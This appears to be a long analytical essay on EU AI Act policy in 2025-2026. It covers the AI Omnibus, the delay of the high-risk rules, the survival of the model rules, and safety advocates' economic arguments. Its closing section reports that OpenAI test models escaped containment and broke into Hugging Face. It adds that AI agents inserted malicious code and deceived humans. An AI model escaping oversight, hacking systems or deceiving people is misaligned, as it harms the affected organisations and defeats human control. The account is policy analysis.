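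The new prohibitions apply to AI systems, but they will also affect how developers train the models behind those systems. The ban covers an image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make sexual images of real people with it without major technical changes, even if the provider never intended that use. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests. Under the preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the ability to generate images, and regulators should take account of how a company releases its system, for instance as open source.

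Existing generative AI systems got less extra time to mark their output than the Commission had proposed. The Parliament's committees wanted a deadline of 2 November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026.

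## How AI safety advocates argued under the competitiveness agenda

Several non-profits outside the EU institutions also defended the model rules. They had long warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and after 2024 they had to make their case to politicians whose first concern was growth. They kept the warnings and added economic reasons for strict rules on frontier models. Some of those reasons hold up well, but others depend on evidence that does not exist yet or support a different policy from the one the groups wanted.

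### The groups and their access

The best-known group is the Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. It is on the EU's transparency register of lobbyists. A 2021 cryptocurrency donation from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made it much wealthier than most groups in its field. The institute publishes the newsletter and a website on the AI Act, and says more than 60,000 professionals use the website's resources every week. That audience is useful to a campaigning organisation because many of these users presumably come for the text of the law and not for the institute's opinions.

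The Future Society had already given the Parliament's rapporteurs input on the AI Omnibus. Pour Demain, a think tank, has offices in Bern and Brussels. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, are both in Paris. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has supplied much of the economic argument.

Some people close to these groups also hold official positions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, chairs the AI Office's scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is its vice-chair. The panel's alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Bengio chaired a working group on the Code of Practice and later joined the senior council of the main strategy paper of 2026.

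### What changed after 2023

In 2023 the case for regulating models was about harm and who should be responsible for it. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises a policy brief by researchers who wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI because of its serious risks. They asked the EU to regulate the technology throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* counts 57 signatories. The lead authors, such as Amba Kak and Timnit Gebru, were better known for work on present harms than on catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's own letter that spring asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither the brief nor the letter was mainly about Europe's economy.

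By July 2025 the advocates' vocabulary had changed slightly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and its allies sent the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) to the commissioners responsible for technology, industry and simplification. The signatories presented the EU's digital laws as the basis for an approach to innovation rooted in rights, consumer protection, safety and trust.

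In autumn 2026 two texts went much further. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera et al., 2026) treats powerful AI as a matter of prosperity and sovereignty as well as safety. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of state and government in the European Council. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they argued for full enforcement of the model rules on safety grounds and said that enforcement would also benefit European companies.

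Safety advocates also kept making their older case. In September 2025 CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, organised an international call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, with more than 200 prominent signatories. In July 2026 CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* compared AI with aviation. It cites the European standard for large aircraft, under which any failure that could destroy the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, or one such failure in about 114,000 years of constant flight. Article 55 of the AI Act sets no numerical limits.

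| Date | Text | Main reasons | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Policy brief (AI Now Institute) | Serious harm from general-purpose AI | Do not exempt the original developers |
| July 2025 | Joint letter (EDRi) | Rights, safety and trust | Do not delay or reopen the Act |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines (CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI) | Unacceptable risks | International limits on AI |
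| September 2026 | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Prosperity, sovereignty and security | Over 40 measures, from data centres to safety technology |
| November 2026 | Letter to the European Council (Uuk) | New dangers, then benefits for companies | Enforce the model rules and verify companies' claims |

Different people wrote these texts for different readers, so the table is better evidence that the debate changed than that any one organisation changed its mind. Some campaigners never adopted the economic language. WeMove Europe's August 2026 petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, calls on the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on the most powerful AI. It also calls for the technology to be developed for human flourishing rather than investors' profit.

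### A handful of mostly foreign companies

The simplest economic argument for the systemic-risk duties is that removing them would save European industry very little. Most companies with models above the compute threshold are American or Chinese, so the largest savings would go to European industry's strongest competitors.

This is largely right for now, and small European firms have mostly complained about other parts of the Act. In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, small firms praise the Act's standards and ask the Commission to delay enforcing the high-risk rules, because the technical standards they need are late.

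The argument that the burden falls on foreign companies does not apply to the documentation and copyright duties, which also bind much smaller European providers. As the Code's chairs warned, more companies will probably cross the threshold unless the Commission raises it. The argument also gets weaker if European policy succeeds and companies such as Mistral catch up with the leaders. It is diplomatically awkward too, because advocates who make it to European politicians confirm what the US government says about EU technology law.

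### Control at the source

A second argument, already made in the 2023 negotiations, is that a model's developer can correct faults that the firms building on it usually cannot. One correction by the developer replaces thousands of separate attempts by customers, so it should cost the economy less overall.

The reasoning is sound for faults in the model itself, such as helping with cyberattacks when asked, but it applies much less to faults that arise in use. A recruitment firm whose tool ranks job applicants unfairly still has to find and fix the problem, however well OpenAI or Mistral tested the underlying model. The model rules make this easier by giving the firm information, but they do not replace any of its duties under the high-risk rules.

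eco, the German internet industry association, drew the opposite conclusion from the same supply chain. Many models can work alone or as parts of high-risk systems, so eco argued that separate timetables create legal uncertainty and discourage investment. It wanted the Commission to extend the delay of the high-risk rules to general-purpose models as well. For a company that makes both a model and a high-risk product, having two dates is a real nuisance. For the recruitment firm it is an advantage, because its supplier should have the documentation ready well before the firm's own duties begin in December 2027. I find eco's case for one timetable weaker than its case for clear guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together.

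### Trust and adoption

Virkkunen has adopted the argument about trust herself. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reports that she told a conference in autumn 2026 that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. The full argument is that companies and public bodies hold back from AI because they do not trust it. Credible rules would make AI safer and show that somebody has checked it, so these organisations would buy more of it and productivity would rise.

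This supports the model rules only if a lack of trust is an important reason for slow adoption and these particular rules increase trust, and neither is obvious. A bank choosing a chatbot worries about wrong answers, customer data and who pays for mistakes. The systemic-risk duties cover biological weapons, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and cyberattacks, and the bank is likely to consider only cyberattacks when buying a chatbot. The high-risk rules and the abandoned AI Liability Directive were closer to its concerns.

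There is also no before-and-after evidence, because the Commission could not enforce the model rules until August 2026. The advocates reason about the rules' effect on adoption but do not measure it. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* does link slow adoption of AI in science to Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own, but the remedy it proposes is a large public research institution to build such models, a "CERN for AI". Its diagnosis could be right even if the model rules have no bearing on the problem.

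The trust argument is more convincing as a case for enforcement than as a case for having rules, because buyers have little reason to feel reassured by duties that nobody checks. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP who had opposed dropping the liability directive, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

### Security, sovereignty and access

The argument about sovereignty gained force in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the US. Days earlier, a group of AI researchers had published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe becomes irrelevant because it fails to compete at the frontier. The scenario had placed such a cut-off in 2029, as Jahangir points out in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*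 (2026) called the order a further step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal.

Safety advocates can present the model rules as part of the competitiveness agenda. Europe depends on models it does not build, and it cannot judge whether they endanger its hospitals or power grids without seeing how they work and how they behave in tests. The Act gives the Commission a legal right to documents and tests that Europe would otherwise have to request as a favour.

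The shock of June 2026, however, was about losing access. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, but nothing in the Act obliges anyone to keep a useful model on sale. The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, responded to the cut-off by demanding a summit and investment in home-grown AI, which is a more direct answer to the problem. Outside experts consulted by the AI Office reached a broader conclusion. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, from July 2026, reports their view that the EU must strengthen its ability to "access, select, control, and benefit from" frontier models. Model rules help with selecting and controlling models, but access requires bargaining power, and RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain.

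### The Transformative AI Strategy for Europe

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published on 14 September 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to join the two agendas. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the paper's senior council, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin AI think tank, was the editorial lead. The senior council included the Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar, and Bengio. Seven research leads from institutions such as Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and the Institut Montaigne did most of the drafting.

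The contributors worked in a personal capacity between May and September. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* received no funding or editorial direction from any company, government or EU institution, which does not rule out philanthropic funding. A few people from industry commented on drafts but had no vote or veto. The paper is expressly not a consensus document, so Vestager and Acemoglu may not support every recommendation.

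The strategy's central idea is that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. Europe could build its own frontier models or secure reliable access to foreign ones, and the strategy concentrates on foreign models because building them is extremely expensive. It opens with warnings of cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control, followed by the claim that even if the world avoids all of these, the wealth and power from AI will by default collect outside Europe. That claim is new compared with 2023, and it gives readers who doubt the catastrophic risks another reason to act.

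Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity and that the strategy aims for 15% by 2030. Because the world total is growing, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to reach that share. If the total doubled by 2030, Europe would need six times what it has now. trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) quotes Schnitzer as saying that Europe needs an extra 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030 if it does not want to depend on foreign powers. She put the investment at about €1.3 trillion, or roughly €29 billion per gigawatt, and said that European companies could not raise it alone. These figures are estimates of what independence would require, not forecasts of what will be built, and they do not measure the cost or benefit of regulation.

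The strategy makes more than 40 recommendations. According to trend.at, they include forming an alliance of member states to secure supply chains, making data centres easier to build, and better protecting critical infrastructure against AI. Stanciuc says the alliance would exploit the rest of the world's dependence on Europe, above all on ASML's chip-making machines. The trend.at summary does not include any recommendation on the AI Act. The recommendations closest to the Act's rules for AI models are to bring leading AI expertise into the European institutions, which would help the AI Office, and to make Europe the world market leader in testing and safety technology.

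The priority on access is also slightly at odds with strict enforcement, because a government that badly wants a foreign company's best model has a reason to go easy on that company. The strategy's answer would presumably be that a Europe with more computing power and control over vital machines would have the leverage to insist on both access and safety. Until then, the two aims can conflict. In November one of its authors presented the strategy to the AI Board, so governments have at least heard the case for it.

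### Testing as a European industry

The hope of leading the market in safety technology is older than the strategy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem* calls the EU "uniquely well-positioned" to develop an AI assurance industry, made up of companies that help others build, test and certify AI. The argument is that legal duties create customers for testing, and European firms learn to serve them and then sell the same services abroad. The centre's *AI preparedness* adds that research on AI safety would give Europe more influence over global standards.

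The Code of Practice creates some demand for outside evaluators, who must normally test systemic-risk models. But there are only a dozen or so developers to hire them, and the Code allows exceptions to external testing and does not require evaluators to be European. Evaluating frontier models well also takes rare skills and deep access to the models, which favours the few organisations that already have both.

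The Act's high-risk rules would create a larger market for AI assurance than its model rules. The Centre for Future Generations describes suppliers that help businesses deploy "legally compliant AI systems", and the high-risk rules cover far more of these businesses. By delaying those rules, the AI Omnibus postponed much of the demand on which a European assurance industry would depend. Advocates who argue that the Act will help build this industry therefore have reason to be dissatisfied with the Omnibus.

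### The November letter to the European Council

Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined the letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to Uuk, they begin by arguing that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems escaped control and attacked European computer networks.

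The signatories first ask for full enforcement of the Act and the Code of Practice. The Commission had sent companies requests for information, and the signatories want it to be ready to escalate to its own evaluations of models, then to fines and removal from the market. These powers already exist, so the request needs political backing but no new law. That may explain why the groups wrote to national leaders, who do not enforce the Act themselves but can make it easier or harder for the Commission to confront American companies.

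The second request is for the capacity to verify what companies report. The most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, including how much computation they used and how their models scored in tests. Fairly simple arithmetic can check some of this. Suppose a company reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the compute threshold, but its records show 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips working on the model for six weeks. On the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, twice the reported figure. Repeating a company's safety tests is much harder and takes specialists. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and experts had asked a year earlier for 100 people in the safety unit. I think this is the strongest request in the letter,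 because the other arguments for the model rules all depend on somebody being able to tell whether a company is complying.

Third, the signatories ask the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a body would also address the complaint that Europe puts itself at a disadvantage by regulating alone.

The last claim is that all this would benefit European companies. This is plausible for firms that build on frontier models, since they would get better-tested components and more reliable information. The benefit is less clear for the harshest measure on the list, which is removing a model from the market. If the Commission did that, every European company that had built a product on the model would have to find a replacement quickly, much as users did when the US restricted Anthropic's models in June. Removal could still be the right decision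 about a dangerous model, but it would hurt European customers too.

### The business case for simplification

Many European founders and scientists share the fear of falling behind but ask for something else. The54 sent its open letter of 15 October 2026, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*, to the EU's national leaders and the presidents of the Commission and the European Council. The coalition is named after 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, though it counts 59 people.

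The first of its five chapters is called "Simplification over Suffocation". The signatories accept that Europe must protect safety and fundamental rights, but write that this "cannot mean burying our innovators in bureaucracy". They welcome the first Digital Omnibus as a start and want the review of the whole digital rulebook to end in binding simplification. Their specific requests in the chapter are a single set of company rules valid in every member state and common treatment of employee stock options. Neither this chapter nor the ones on scaling, investment and talent mention the AI Act by name or its rules for models. Funding is more urgent because the EU is negotiating its budget for 2028 to 2034, and the signatories want a dedicated allocation for AI.

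The letter is therefore poor evidence of a business revolt against the systemic-risk duties. Opponents of those duties could still use it, since a review of the entire digital rulebook includes the AI Act. The two camps also overlap. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) lists Aghion and Anton Osika, chief executive of the software company Lovable, among the supporters, and both sat on the strategy's senior council. Wanting fewer rules for start-ups is compatible with wanting strict rules for the developers of the models they use.

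### The rights groups' objection

That combination worries groups that work on discrimination, policing and consumer protection. If the main argument for the model rules is that a few foreign companies pay for them, then the high-risk rules, which bind many European employers, banks and public authorities, look like the expensive part of the Act. Politicians who accept that argument have a reason to protect the model rules and postpone the high-risk rules, as the EU did in 2026, whatever its reasons.

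Rights groups also had reason to doubt that frontier safety would include their concerns. The Code's drafters had removed discrimination from the list of risks every developer must assess. The strategy of September 2026 leaves out child safety, the distribution of gains from AI and human-centred deployment, although it calls each of them important and urgent. In their letter of July 2025, the groups defended the Act as a whole but noted strong criticism of the Code. The copy in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites a report on how large technology companies had weakened the Code. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, written before the final negotiations on the AI Omnibus, organisations and experts objected to the amending law's content and called its procedure deeply flawed.

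Some safety groups, such as CeSIA, do not deserve the criticism. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, a CeSIA paper, argues that delaying the high-risk rules weakens protection for citizens and sets a dangerous precedent for further demands. It also makes the good legal point that, although the Commission justified the delay by citing late technical standards, Article 41 of the Act allowed it to write its own provisional specifications.

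The two kinds of group had unequal access while this was being decided. The Act's Advisory Forum lets civil society and companies advise the Commission. Applications closed in September 2025, but rights groups were still complaining about the delay in setting it up in April 2026, a month before the deal on the AI Omnibus (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The Forum did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026. Its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs, which gave the rights groups a formal voice four months after the law they had opposed took effect.

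## Why the model rules were spared and the high-risk rules delayed

Officials said they delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late, but they said much less about why they left the model rules alone. The best-supported explanation is that the Code of Practice was finished in time and few European companies had much to gain from a delay. Other explanations fit only part of the record. Two cases that help test them are the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission dropped, and the compute threshold, which remained despite heavy lobbying.

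| Explanation | What should have happened if it was decisive | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: the model duties already applied | The EU changed only rules that had not started | Partly documented |
| Readiness: the Code was finished and the standards were not | The EU delayed only rules that lacked practical guidance | Documented for the high-risk rules |
| Who pays: mostly large American companies | Relief went to rules that burden many European companies | Mostly inference |
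| Consent: most leading developers had signed the Code | Signatories stopped lobbying against the rules | Inference |
| Sovereignty: a concession would have looked like surrender to the US | The EU refused what the US wanted | Inference |
| Advocacy: safety groups and the Act's negotiators defended the rules | Rules with determined defenders survived | Inference |
| Postponement: the harder questions could wait | Disputed points moved to a later review | Partly documented |

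### The official reasons

In the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union blame late standards and slow national preparations for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". When negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, the European Commission said the new dates would help ensure that standards and other support were in place before the high-risk rules began. Neither statement deals with the model rules.

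The Commission comes closest to giving an official reason for sparing the model rules in its memorandum to the proposed European Parliament and Council regulation. It notes there that the model duties are "already applicable" and names the Code among the measures that made the Act clearer. This describes the law but does not quite justify the decision to leave those duties unchanged.

Governments do not seem to have pressed for a fuller answer. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) groups the Commission's replies to their questions under eleven headings, none of which is about the duties of model providers. This is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because they were asking about the proposed amendments.

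### Duties already in force

The Commission treated the starting date of the model rules as settled fairly early, at least in public. Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commission still planned to start them on 2 August, although the Code was overdue and it was considering "all options" for simplifying the Act. In July it defended the dates for both the model rules and the high-risk rules as legal deadlines. By November it was proposing to delay the high-risk rules, so a legal deadline was not enough to protect a rule.

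Duties may be harder to weaken once they are in force. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* warns that reopening laws before they apply lets powerful companies treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. The model duties already applied by November 2025, so companies had lost that chance. The liability directive fits this pattern at the other extreme, since it had never become law and the Commission could withdraw it alone.

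The legislators weakened the AI literacy duty but spared the model rules, although both were late additions that the Commission had not proposed in 2021. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on public authorities, a change it estimated would save companies about €223 million a year, more than half of the savings it expected from the whole AI proposal. In the final law, the legislators instead reduced the companies' duty to taking measures that support staff's AI literacy.

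The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the Commission still proposed narrowing its definition of personal data in the same package, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). Timing therefore explains why the model duties did not get a new starting date, but not why the legislators also left their content unchanged.

### A finished Code and missing standards

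Virkkunen argued for delay a week before the proposal. Kroet (2025), in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, quotes her as saying that the standards for the August 2026 stage did not exist yet and that companies needed them a year in advance.

The European Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early and received 44 replies. It estimated that following the high-risk rules would cost 34% more without standards, an extra €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and many respondents could not give a figure. The Commission also told governments in December 2025 that the standards were voluntary and that companies could comply without them. The delay was therefore a political choice about the extra cost of complying without standards.

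The model rules nearly had the same problem. Pinsent Masons reports that the chief executives who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 complained that the model duties would start while the Code "has yet to be released". The chairs delivered it a week later. According to Duball's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*, the Commission had earlier considered pausing some of the model requirements because the Code was late. McNamara, who later became the rapporteur, called a delay acceptable at the time but worried that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long. If the chairs had still been drafting in November, the Commission might well have put the model rules into the Omnibus too.

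The Code appeared about three weeks before the duties began, which was still far too late by Virkkunen's yardstick of a year. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so developers had almost 13 months between the finished Code and the first possible penalty. Kroet reports that drafts of the Omnibus would similarly have let national authorities impose fines under other parts of the Act only from August 2027. The model rules already had the kind of grace period that some businesses wanted for the high-risk rules.

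Readiness is the best single explanation for the different dates. It does not explain why the Commission kept the compute threshold, which it could have raised without suspending any duty. The Code would have worked just as well for the fewer companies above a higher threshold.

### Who pays for each set of rules

The Code's chairs drafted the safety chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The high-risk rules affect far more: when the European Commission calculated the cost of registering AI systems, it estimated that up to 7,425 companies develop potentially high-risk ones. It assumed that a third of the roughly 223,000 EU companies using AI also develop it, and that a tenth of those developers work on high-risk systems. Employers and banks that only use such systems also have duties under the rules.

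The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and in one Commission consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named that timetable as their main difficulty with the Act. By contrast, the pressure to revise the systemic-risk threshold for models came mostly from outside Europe. The Commission's table of expected savings does not include the model duties.

The politicians in charge also talked mostly about European product makers and start-ups. In March 2026 Kokalari, the other rapporteur, said the EU should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The remark is good evidence of whose costs Kokalari had in mind, but it does not show that anyone spared the model rules because Americans would pay for them.

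The AI literacy duty supports this explanation. Like the model rules, it was a late addition and already in force, but it applied to every company that provides or uses AI systems. It was also vaguer, because no code explained what a "sufficient" level of literacy was. The liability directive fits too, since it would have made European companies of all kinds easier to sue.

Legislators neither raised the threshold, which would have let Mistral grow further before taking on the safety duties, nor lowered the maximum fines for smaller model providers. They could have done either if they had been choosing which rules to delay by the nationality of the companies that pay for compliance. The distribution of costs therefore looks more like a reason why so few people fought the model rules than a test legislators deliberately applied. A manufacturer with an urgent problem could take it to its own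 government, and several governments did press for a pause in summer 2025, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Almost no European company outside the technology sector had a comparable problem with Article 55.

### Signatures and American pressure

Most leading developers had signed the Code and started spending money on compliance by the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Suspending the duties would have rewarded Meta for refusing to sign. NGOs made a similar argument against delaying the high-risk rules, warning that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance, but they did not persuade the legislators.

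Lobbying also continued after the signing, and CCIA Europe was still attacking the compute threshold in November. The signatures may have moderated companies' demands, since Meta wanted the whole Act paused while others mostly wanted adjustments. But the companies signed after the Commission refused in July to pause the rules, and probably partly because of that refusal. Their consent can therefore hardly explain the decision, though it may have made a later suspension less attractive.

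According to the sovereignty argument, postponing the systemic-risk duties would have looked like a concession to the United States. The US government had opposed the draft Code in April 2025, and American developers would have benefited most from a delay. The Commission would therefore have had trouble presenting a postponement as help for European industry. The high-risk delay was easier to defend because European companies and governments had asked for it.

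This is plausible, but the Commission's decision to announce the withdrawal of the liability directive during the Paris summit, despite the risk of looking weak, is evidence against it. Officials may have become more careful after the criticism that followed, but that is a guess. Kroet reports that the Commission repeatedly denied giving in to outside pressure over a possible delay to parts of the Act. It proposed a delay shortly afterwards. The denials do little to explain why it treated the model rules and the high-risk rules differently.

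The Jacques Delors Centre argues that where foreign companies dominate a market, looser rules may entrench them and do little for European business. It made this argument against the whole digital package, including the high-risk delay, but legislators still adopted the delay.

### What the advocates achieved

Safety groups and the Act's negotiators publicly defended the model rules, which survived. But their allies in civil society could not stop the high-risk delay or save the liability directive. Even determined defenders evidently could not prevent changes that governments or European industry wanted.

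The negotiators probably had more influence on the Code. Its drafters partly met their demands on fundamental rights, although rights groups were making the same complaint and may deserve as much credit. The model rules were fairly easy to defend in the Parliament, where no proposal to suspend the duties reached the committee report.

### Questions left for later

Some lobbyists never expected the Omnibus to settle everything. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asks legislators to fix the timetable first to remove the "artificial time pressure" on the debate. They could then assess whether the Act works and where it needs improvement. This order made sense for opponents of the model rules, because a dispute over the threshold could have held up the delay that most of industry wanted.

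The Commission planned a similar sequence. It called the Omnibus a first step, to be followed by the Digital Fitness Check, which would examine the combined effect of EU digital laws and identify further changes for the second half of its term.

The most convincing explanation for why the threshold survived is that legislators postponed the decision. The Commission could still change the number by delegated act, so legislators could ignore the complaints without rejecting them. The threshold's survival is therefore poor evidence that they thought 10^25 was the right figure.

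Critics thought the legislators had postponed far too much. Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the delay only gave the EU more time. A company without a usable standard in August 2026 may still not have one in December 2027, and a start-up that does not know which assessments it needs will remain unsure for longer. The Good Lobby likewise objects that "a delay is not a solution" when the rules have become too complicated to work as intended.

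Raposo counts the compute threshold among the problems the law left unsolved, because only a few frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses it. But those developers most need to know, and a company far below the threshold can usually tell from the size of its model and training data. A stronger objection, which the Omnibus also left unaddressed, is that the threshold stays fixed while frontier models advance.

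The criticism that the law fixed nothing is overstated for the high-risk rules. The legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance. They also allowed the Commission to limit some high-risk requirements where another EU product law already gives equal protection. Raposo herself welcomes the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The criticism is more accurate for the model rules, because the law neither delayed them nor clarified the duties they impose.

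Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) takes a milder view of the proposal, calling it "calibration, not capitulation". The law firm points out that heavy enforcement was never going to start immediately, just as large fines under the GDPR came only after investigations had matured.

### Weakened without an amendment

If enforcement takes years, developers lose little by the original dates being kept. That supports a more cynical explanation, that opponents of the model rules did not need a delay because they had already got much of what they wanted by other means.

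The Code lets each company set its own risk levels, the duties applied for a year without fines, and older models have until August 2027. The AI Office is also small for its task. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), the spokesman who ruled out a pause also said that when signatories would start applying the Code was open to discussion.

Verdict similarly argues that extra time for older AI models lets established companies carry on while new competitors bear the full cost of compliance, and that the law may end up "strong on paper" but "toothless in practice". On this account, companies concentrated on the high-risk rules in 2026 because they had already secured a tolerable version of the model rules, while most of the cost of the high-risk rules was still to come.

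Much of this is true, but it does not show that the shift toward competitiveness left the rules without practical force. The year without fines and the extra time for older models were in the Act as adopted in 2024, before Draghi presented his report. The final Code still forbids signatories from releasing a model whose risks they have found unacceptable. Meta would have had little reason to refuse to sign the Code if it had no practical force.

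The Commission also kept preparing to enforce the model rules while the Omnibus was under negotiation. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, the Commission published detailed draft rules for supervising GPAI models on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. This suggests that it intended to enforce the duties.

The complaint about staff is harder to dismiss because the Parliament and governments can still weaken enforcement through the EU's budget without amending the Act.

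## The summer 2026 incidents and the new party and government positions

The Council approved the AI Omnibus, the law amending the AI Act, on 29 June 2026. In July, OpenAI models left a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts openly available models. The breach came too late to affect the Omnibus, but it changed the later debate. By autumn, most of the politicians who spoke about frontier models wanted international rules for them. They disagreed much more about how forcefully the EU should use its existing rules.

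### The breach at Hugging Face and the incidents after it

OpenAI was still testing the models when they escaped, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of a New York Times report by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang. That made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach, because it generally exempts testing before release.

The victim was another AI company, Hugging Face, which has French founders and its headquarters in New York. Developers throughout Europe download models from it. In 2025 it had advised the drafters of the Code of Practice to worry less about future risks. The drafters kept loss of control and cyber offence on the mandatory list of risks, and the July breach seems to have involved both.

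Incidents involving Anthropic's models followed. Virkkunen later said that AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans that summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, so critics could argue that its commitments were too weak, or that nobody was checking whether companies kept them. The second point was true in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

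### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

On 16 September, in her State of the Union address to the Parliament, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier". She was echoing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just published an essay urging companies to develop their most advanced models more slowly.

The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists two initiatives on the risks of frontier models. The Commission would bring the main frontier developers together to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts" to pace the development of these models. It would also continue working with like-minded partners on testing models, verifying claims about them and warning early of dangers. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the UK among those partners.

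Both initiatives are modest. The first lets the companies set the pace and offers them help. Neither is a new law or concerns enforcement of the AI Act, although the Commission had gained its powers over model developers six weeks earlier.

Von der Leyen's other message about frontier AI was that Europe could draw the greatest value from the technology without developing it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission's message was that European AI was essential to the continent's independence. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published two days before the speech, also focused on access to foreign models. If Europe does not expect to lead at the frontier, it loses little when the leaders slow down, so pacing is easier to advocate in Brussels than in Washington.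 Von der Leyen emphasised using AI and promised initiatives in November for health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) continued to support simplification, crediting the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals with cutting administrative costs by around €17 billion a year. She also asked national governments for a pact against "gold-plating", the habit of adding national requirements on top of EU law.

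Other statements from Brussels were firmer. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported, as the debate over Amodei's essay began, that the EU wanted AI companies to prove they complied with safety rules to operate there. Virkkunen told a conference that she would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, but acknowledged that the US government opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation. President Donald Trump had called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax". Virkkunen also said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules, and she wanted national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely.

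The whole Commission may not have agreed on what to do next. Satariano and Kang, who interviewed more than 20 people, found in late September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting if other countries did not follow. That concern is a good reason to want global rules, but also a reason for the Commission to wait before using European ones.

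### The October debate in the Parliament

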